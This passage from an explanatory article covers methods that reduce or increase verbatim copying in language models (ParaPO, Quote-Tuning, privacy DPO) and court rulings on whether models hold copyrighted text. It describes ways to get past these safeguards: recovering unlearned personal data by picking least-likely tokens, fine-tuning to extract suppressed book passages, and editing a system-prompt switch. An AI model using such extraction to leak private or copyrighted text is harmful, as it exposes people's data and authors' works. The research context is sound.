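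| Unlearning books, NPO | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
| Fine-tuning on paraphrases only | 31.9 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| ParaPO with random passages | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

*Unlearning* methods train a model to stop producing chosen texts. Gradient ascent does this by raising the loss on those texts, the reverse of ordinary training, while negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses a version of the DPO loss with a rejected text but no preferred one. Both methods were trained on the same books used in the test and almost eliminated copying from them, but they barely changed overlap in creative writing. ParaPO trained on web pages and none of the test snippets, yet it cut book copying from 15.6 to 1.6 per cent, so the model must have learned something more general than to avoid the 16,000 passages it was trained on.

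Fine-tuning on the paraphrases alone had little effect, which suggests that preference training reduces copying mainly by lowering the probability of the original text. The comparison is inexact because the fine-tuning run used a much higher learning rate, but other work supports this explanation. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) concludes from a theoretical analysis that DPO lowers the probability of rejected text faster than it raises that of preferred text.

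The improvement in creative writing was uneven. Overlap fell from 22.3 to 13.7 per cent in speeches but only from 12.4 to 11.9 per cent in poems. The share of 5-grams that matched the corpus hardly changed in any genre. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learns to stop reproducing a memorised passage after it has written a good part of it. If so, ParaPO would shorten copied passages without removing stock phrases.

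Llama's scores for knowledge, mathematics and reasoning fell by 2.8 to 4.5 points. Qwen2.5 7B lost less, and its mathematics score rose by 3 points. Overlap in its creative writing fell from 15.1 to 10.2 per cent.

### Why use memorised passages?

Chen and colleagues also ran ParaPO on randomly chosen passages and concluded that using memorised ones is crucial. Their figures support this best for books, where random passages reduced copying only about a fifth as much as memorised ones did. The proportion was about half in creative writing and three-quarters on web snippets. Part of ParaPO's effect may therefore come from something both sets of training pairs share, such as the style of Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote every preferred text.

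Chen and colleagues explain the rest by suggesting that it is hard for a model to prefer one text to another unless it has memorised one of them. A memorised passage has a much higher probability than a paraphrase of it. At a probability of 0.95 per token, a 96-token passage has a log-probability of about −5 nats, while a paraphrase of the same length at 0.3 per token has one of about −116. Two versions of an unmemorised passage would both be near the lower figure, so only features such as style would distinguish them. *Hubble* (2025), which studied models trained on deliberately inserted texts, provides some support. Its models began to favour whichever of two paraphrases had been inserted after as few as four copies.

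If probability is the signal, ParaPO should also lower the probability of memorised text that it never trained on. Chen and colleagues checked 10,000 other web documents and found that the most predictable snippets tended to lose the most probability. This fits the prediction, although some of those snippets may have been boilerplate that any model would predict.

Random pairs may also work less well because their rejected text is already unlikely, which can cause DPO to raise the probability of the model's most likely outputs. Mouiche and Bahi found that ordinary DPO on Pythia 410M lowered the log-probability of unrelated answers by 27.6 nats and raised that of the model's most likely outputs by 5.9. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that this "squeezing effect" strengthens as the rejected text becomes less likely. Training against random passages could therefore raise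 the probability of outputs that were already likely, including memorised passages. Nobody has tested this for ParaPO, and copying still fell overall with random passages.

### Less copying and accurate quotation

After ParaPO training, the base model's recall of texts it was asked to quote also fell from 26.5 to 1.5 per cent. Recall fell less when Chen and colleagues applied ParaPO to the finished Tülu 3 8B. The last column below gives the score on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges how well answers follow instructions.

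| Version of Tülu 3 8B | Web snippets reproduced (%) | 11-gram overlap in creative writing (%) | Quotations recalled (%) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ParaPO | 19.9 | 8.7 | 28.0 | 32.8 |
| ParaPO | 15.7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 32.6 |
| ParaPO with random passages | 18.3 | 7.1 | 24.5 | 33.9 |
| ParaPO plus ordinary preference pairs | 16.7 | 7.1 | 16.5 | 34.1 |
| Controlled ParaPO, copying off | 7.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 | 23.9 |
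| Controlled ParaPO, copying on | 16.1 | 8.6 | 27.5 | 34.8 |

The plain method always prefers the paraphrase, so the model cannot learn from it that someone who asks for the Gettysburg Address wants Lincoln's exact words. Using random passages gave the same creative-writing overlap as the version with ordinary preference pairs mixed in and preserved far more quotations, so it may be the better choice for a developer who cares mainly about creative writing.

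The controlled version uses a *system prompt*, an instruction that a developer places before the conversation. In each pair, the prompt is either "Copying: No", with the paraphrase preferred, or "Copying: Yes", with the original preferred. Training also includes an equal number of ordinary preference pairs to help preserve other abilities. With "Copying: Yes", the model recalls 27.5 per cent of quotations, almost as many as before. With "Copying: No", it reproduces 7.6 per cent of web snippets, less than half as many as under the plain method.

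Turning copying off still makes the model worse at following instructions, lowering its AlpacaEval 2 score by almost nine points. The setting also applies to everything the model writes under that system prompt, so a developer would have to choose in advance whether to allow copying. A user who asks for an original speech that ends with a famous line needs both original writing and copying in one answer.

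ParaPO also had little effect on copying that doesn't depend on wording. On CopyBench, the proportion of Tülu 3's stories that had more than four events in common with a book fell from 2.0 to 1.2 per cent, but the proportion that had more than two characters in common with the book rose from 5.9 to 6.4 per cent.

### Training models to quote

In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) wanted models to copy more, so they trained them to quote Wikipedia from memory. A quotation is easier to check than other fluent text because readers can search for it in a trusted source.

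Quote-Tuning samples several answers to each question and scores each by the share of its 25-character sequences that occur in Wikipedia. It then pairs a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length and trains the model with DPO to prefer the higher-scoring one. Since the model generated both answers, the training mostly makes it use wording it could already produce.

| Model and task | Before | Best of 32 answers | After Quote-Tuning |
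|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, factual questions | 34.9 | 50.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, questions from a Reddit forum | 26.8 | 37.6 | 41.4 |
| Llama 2 7B base, continuing Wikipedia articles | 25.7 | 47.9 | 59.2 |

The figures are average quoting scores in per cent. The last row shows a gain of 130 per cent, and in every row a single answer from the trained model quotes more than the best of 32 from the original. Fine-tuning the base model on real Wikipedia text raised its score only to 29.1 per cent. Training did not include the Reddit questions, so the increase in quoting carried over to a new kind of question.

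Quoting more also made the chat model somewhat more accurate. In one example, the original model named LeBron James as the basketball player with the most MVP awards, while the trained model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 46.6 to 51.5 per cent, but scores on four general tests fell by less than two points each.

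A high quoting score doesn't prove that an answer is right. A model could attach the genuine Wikipedia phrase "won the award a record six times" to the wrong player. The score counts matches of 25 characters, which is only about four or five words, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many short quotations can score the same as a few long ones. They also warn that the method could expose private or copyrighted text if the source corpus contains any.

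Reinforcement learning can also reward copying directly. To detect training data, Yin, Morris and colleagues rewarded models for continuations that resembled the real ending of a document or one of several decoys (*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, 2026). Documents from the training data became easier to reconstruct than others. Olmo 3 7B Instruct reproduced an average of 2.4 per cent of the word sequences in the endings of arXiv papers before this training and 5.0 per cent after it. In a test of Qwen2 7B on Wikipedia articles, however, the average fell from 7.6 to 6.0 per cent.

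ParaPO and Quote-Tuning both use DPO, but they had opposite effects on copying because they train the model to prefer different texts. Controlled ParaPO shows this most clearly, because it keeps the loss and the kind of pairs the same and only swaps which text is preferred.

### Preference pairs for privacy

In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) tested whether preference pairs about privacy could reduce leaks of personal data. They invented 100 private identifiers and wrote pairs in which the rejected answer revealed an identifier and the preferred one didn't. They added 269, 538 or 1,076 of these pairs to 1,000 ordinary pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained two small Gemma models with DPO.

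| Model and privacy pairs added | Log-probability of identifier, nats per token | Helpfulness accuracy | Harmlessness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M, none | −8.0 | 57.9% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 3 270M, 1,076 | −10.6 | 58.8% | 42.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, none | −7.3 | 61.1% | 44.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 1,076 | −31.9 | 59.8% | 48.9% |

Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability per token than the other answer. Helpfulness barely changed. Harmlessness fell steadily in the smaller model as the researchers added privacy pairs, but showed no consistent trend in the larger one. All the harmlessness scores are below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they are weak evidence of how safe either model is.

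The identifiers became less likely, but this doesn't show that the models forgot anything. The models without privacy pairs had never seen the identifiers and already gave their tokens an average probability below one in a thousand, so DPO lowered the probability of text that the models would almost never have written. Yang and colleagues tested the same 100 identifiers used to build the pairs, so the study can't show whether the models learned a general habit of withholding private data. They also didn't try to extract the identifiers, and they say their method offers no formal guarantee of privacy.

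### Erasing text or withholding it

The evidence suggests that controlled ParaPO suppresses memorised quotations without erasing them. With the same weights, the model recalls 27.5 per cent of quotations when copying is switched on and 10.5 per cent when it is off, so the missing quotations must still be in the model. Chen and colleagues draw the same conclusion. Plain ParaPO has no such switch, and Chen and colleagues didn't try to recover the lost quotations by further training, so some of that text could be gone.

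Lowering a text's probability can leave evidence of what the text was. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, taught a model invented personal details and then applied five unlearning methods, including NPO. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, the model usually answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. But the researchers recovered up to 97 per cent of the postcodes by picking the *least* likely letter or digit at each step, because training had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the ranking. The identifiers at −31.9 nats per token might be open to the same attack.

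Other evidence suggests that NPO can resist at least one method of recovering text. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) describes a form of further training that brought back much of the text that models had stopped producing after ordinary training on other data. This method recovered almost nothing more from two versions of GPT-2 Medium treated with NPO. The share of target texts recovered went from 71.0 to 71.3 per cent in one and stayed at 32.0 per cent in the other. NPO may have erased the remaining texts, or a different method might still recover them.

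Even edits aimed at individual passages don't reliably stop a model from reproducing them. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) changed a few weights in OLMo-7B for each of 634 memorised continuations. They say they aim to suppress the text rather than remove it. The model still reproduced about 24 per cent of the continuations, nearly or exactly word for word, in at least one of 21 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't report a similar test with repeated attempts for ParaPO.

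The difference matters most for models with public weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep "Copying: No" in the system prompt, but anyone who downloads the weights can change it to "Copying: Yes".

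## How have courts treated models that hold text but rarely output it?

In 2023, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies" of their training material and described a model as a large set of numbers. Google also said in 2023 that "there is no copy of the training data" in a model. Liu and colleagues quote these statements in their study of copyrighted books and argue that their results contradict both.

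A model that can output hundreds of consecutive words of a novel must contain the information needed to produce them. It does not store its training documents as files, and nobody has shown that it could reproduce more than a small part of them. Courts have disagreed about whether such a model is a copy of the novel.

### Two California rulings on fair use

US law permits some unlicensed copying as *fair use*. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant used and the effect on the work's market. In separate rulings in June 2025, two judges of the same federal court held that it was fair use for AI companies to train language models on the plaintiffs' books.

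In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the training of Claude. They claimed that each model kept "compressed" copies of their books and could have recited them almost word for word. In his *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge William Alsup assumed this was true without deciding whether it was. Anthropic had asked for a decision without a trial, so he had to read the evidence in the authors' favour.

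Even on that assumption, Alsup ruled for Anthropic on training. Any copies inside the model served the same new purpose as the training itself, and the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy. Anthropic's software filtered prompts and answers. Alsup compared this to Google Books, which scanned whole books but showed users only snippets. If users had received infringing text, Alsup wrote, the authors "would have a different case".

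The safeguard in *Bartz* was a filter outside the model, and Judge Alsup left the later stages of training out of his analysis, so the ruling isn't evidence that post-training prevents copying. The law firm Wiggin and Dana, in its commentary *Bartz v. Anthropic*, adds that the ruling doesn't address whether the model's output was legal before filtering.

Alsup refused to excuse Anthropic for keeping millions of pirated books in a permanent library. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The settlement won final approval in July 2026. The dispute was about how Anthropic got the books, not what its models store.

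Post-training mattered in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which thirteen authors brought over Meta's Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that Meta had post-trained Llama to stop it from memorising and outputting certain text, and that these "mitigations" seemed to have worked. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make a model reproduce its training data, but never got more than 50 tokens (here, words and punctuation marks) from the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens in 60 per cent of tests from the Llama model that reproduced the most text, and accepted that Llama could not reproduce any significant percentage of the books.

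Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books, which is reasonable if 50 tokens is the most it will produce. But 60 per cent is a high figure as evidence of memorisation, because by the earlier estimate, a model that had never seen a passage would write 50 tokens of it less than once in 10²⁶ attempts. That Llama model had memorised some of the plaintiffs' text, unless the prompts revealed the words or the passages were widely quoted on the web.

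The figures are weaker evidence that the mitigations worked, because Chhabria doesn't compare Llama before and after post-training. A model that had never memorised much of these books would have given the same result. An extraction test that uses the usual 50-token continuation also can't detect longer matches. The results don't apply to other books either. Lemley and Cooper showed that Llama 3.1 70B can continue the opening of *Harry Potter*.

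Chhabria went on to separate three ways in which training could harm the market for a book:

- The model could output the book's text. Chhabria rejected this argument because Llama output so little. In the Google Books case, users could see scattered snippets adding up to 16 per cent of a book, and the appeals court still found no significant harm.
- Authors could lose the fees that AI companies might pay to train on their books. Chhabria held that the law doesn't entitle authors to this market.
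- The model could help people produce floods of competing books that copy no wording. Chhabria thought this argument could often win, but the thirteen authors had offered almost no evidence for it.

The two judges reached the same result but disagreed on whether to count the third kind of harm, which is competition from works that don't copy the originals. Alsup dismissed it by comparing it to teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria called that analogy "inapt" because one person with a language model can generate countless competing works.

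The *Kadrey* ruling binds only those thirteen authors. Hogan Lovells' *Kadrey et. Al. v. Meta Platforms Inc* lists the case as active, with other copyright claims continuing. According to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, the combined suits brought by authors and news publishers, including the *New York Times*, against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026.

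### Is a trained model itself a copy?

Neither California judge had to decide this, but courts in London and Munich did in November 2025, a week apart.

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over lyrics by nine authors. GEMA alleged that ChatGPT had given users large parts of the lyrics word for word in reply to simple requests, according to Taylor Wessing's summary in *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court held that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics both in the model and in the chatbot's answers, according to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (2025).

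The judges inferred the reproduction in the model's parameters from the reproduction in its outputs. The law firm Peterka Partners reports that they treated near-identical answers to simple prompts as evidence that the model had memorised the lyrics. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* adds that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were "often close to 100%", which is the sharp peak in the output distribution that defines memorisation.

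OpenAI relied on a copyright exception for *text and data mining*, which lets people copy works to analyse them. The court accepted that the exception covers assembling a training dataset, but held that it does not cover memorised lyrics, because they stay in the finished model and serve no further analysis. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the answers, because the prompts were so simple (Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* gives the court's reasons in English).

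The models in question, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, had both been through post-training. Preference training is unlikely to suppress lyrics that a user has asked for, as with the sonnet in the earlier example. A songwriter can learn almost nothing about how models handle such requests from a low rate of copying in stories or essays.

An appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*. The lower court saw no need to refer the question to the European Court of Justice (Grünecker, *AI and Copyright Law*, 2025), so the ruling doesn't settle the law for the rest of the EU.

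In the London case, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which develops the image generator Stable Diffusion. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence that any training took place in the UK. It had also dropped its copyright claim over outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. The remaining copyright question was whether the model was an "infringing copy", which a company may not import into the UK or distribute there.

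In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court of Justice held that the model's weights were not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Getty had argued that the weights counted as an infringing copy because making them had involved copying the photographs, but it did not claim that the weights contained the photographs. Smith reasoned that an infringing copy must contain the work at some point, even if only briefly, and that these weights never had.

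One expert told the court that the weights took up 3.44 gigabytes and one of the training datasets about 220 terabytes. The weights are about 64,000 times smaller than that dataset, so they can't store every image, but they could store a few. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can output near-identical copies of some training images, but Smith had no evidence that it had memorised any of Getty's.

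The Munich and London rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. In the Munich case, the model output lyrics almost unchanged, while in London Getty conceded that Stable Diffusion contained no copies of its images. Smith also accepted that an infringing copy can be purely electronic. Under that reasoning, a novelist who proved that a language model had memorised a book might succeed where Getty failed.

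Tobitt (2025) reported that Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, described the Court of Appeal hearing as imminent in 2026. The appeal doesn't depend on memorisation, since Getty still argues that a model can be an infringing copy without containing a copy.

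### A working safeguard or a hidden copy?

The best legal argument for safeguards comes from Alsup's reading of Google Books. Google kept complete scans, but the decision depended on how much text the public could read. By the same reasoning, post-training that makes a model output a novel's text less often protects the novelist's sales, whether or not the text is still in the weights.

This argument depends on who controls the model. Google kept its scans on its own servers, and Anthropic can do the same with Claude and its filters. Meta publishes Llama's weights, so anyone can train the model further and undo the safeguard. Liu and colleagues recovered book passages by fine-tuning models, and they argue that this undermines a premise of the two US rulings. Their objection has some force even for models that companies run themselves, because GPT-4o returned long passages after they fine-tuned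 it through OpenAI's own service. But it doesn't overturn either ruling, because Alsup had already assumed extensive memorisation and Chhabria's conclusion rested on tests of thirteen authors' books. New plaintiffs would need evidence that users can get substantial text from their own works.

Cooper and Grimmelmann start from the opposite view, that a model which has memorised a work is a copy of it even when it outputs nothing, much as a DVD in a drawer is still a copy of a film. On this view, post-training that only suppresses the text would leave the copy in place.

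However, a model can be a copy and still be lawful. Alsup assumed that Claude's models contained copies and still found fair use. German law has no equally general defence, so OpenAI had few other defences once the Munich court rejected the exception for text and data mining.

A developer's obligations also depend on which view a court takes. Blocking some prompts was enough to end Getty's copyright claim over outputs. But according to Hogan Lovells, the Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, which an output filter cannot achieve. Publishing weights is also riskier if they count as a copy. Smith found that if Stable Diffusion had been an infringing copy, each UK download would have counted as importing it, but using it on servers abroad would not have.

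### What a reproduction rate can prove

Lawyers on both sides cite measured rates of copying, but a single rate isn't equally relevant to the claims that a model memorised a text, that it reproduces the text, and that its output replaces the original in the market.

| Claim | If a test finds copying | If a test finds little or none |
|---|---|---|
| The model has memorised the work | Strong evidence, if the match is long and the prompt didn't supply it | Weak evidence against, since other prompts or more training may bring the text out |
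| Users will receive the text | Shows that they can, and how often for similar prompts | Limits how often they will, but only for similar prompts and the same product |
| Outputs will replace the original | Depends on how much text comes out, in what order and how easily | Makes replacement by copying unlikely, but not competition from new works |

The size of a test matters most for the second claim. A test of a thousand answers that finds no copy of the passage cannot rule out a rate of 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 copies per million answers. A popular chatbot could therefore pass the test and still reproduce the passage every day.

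For the third claim, the same match can be trivial in a long work but serious in a short one. A 50-token match is 0.04 per cent of a 90,000-word novel but 15 per cent of a 250-word song. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria noted that a continuous block of 16 per cent of a book would raise a very different question from scattered snippets, and that even a short extract can matter if it is the heart of the work.

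Chhabria's worry about floods of competing books would have remained even if the model had never reproduced its training text. To show that kind of harm, authors would need evidence that the model can write such books, that readers buy them instead of the authors' own, and that training on copyrighted books made the model better at writing them. The only sales evidence in the case came from Meta, whose expert found no discernible effect on the plaintiffs' sales in the period shortly after Llama 3's release.
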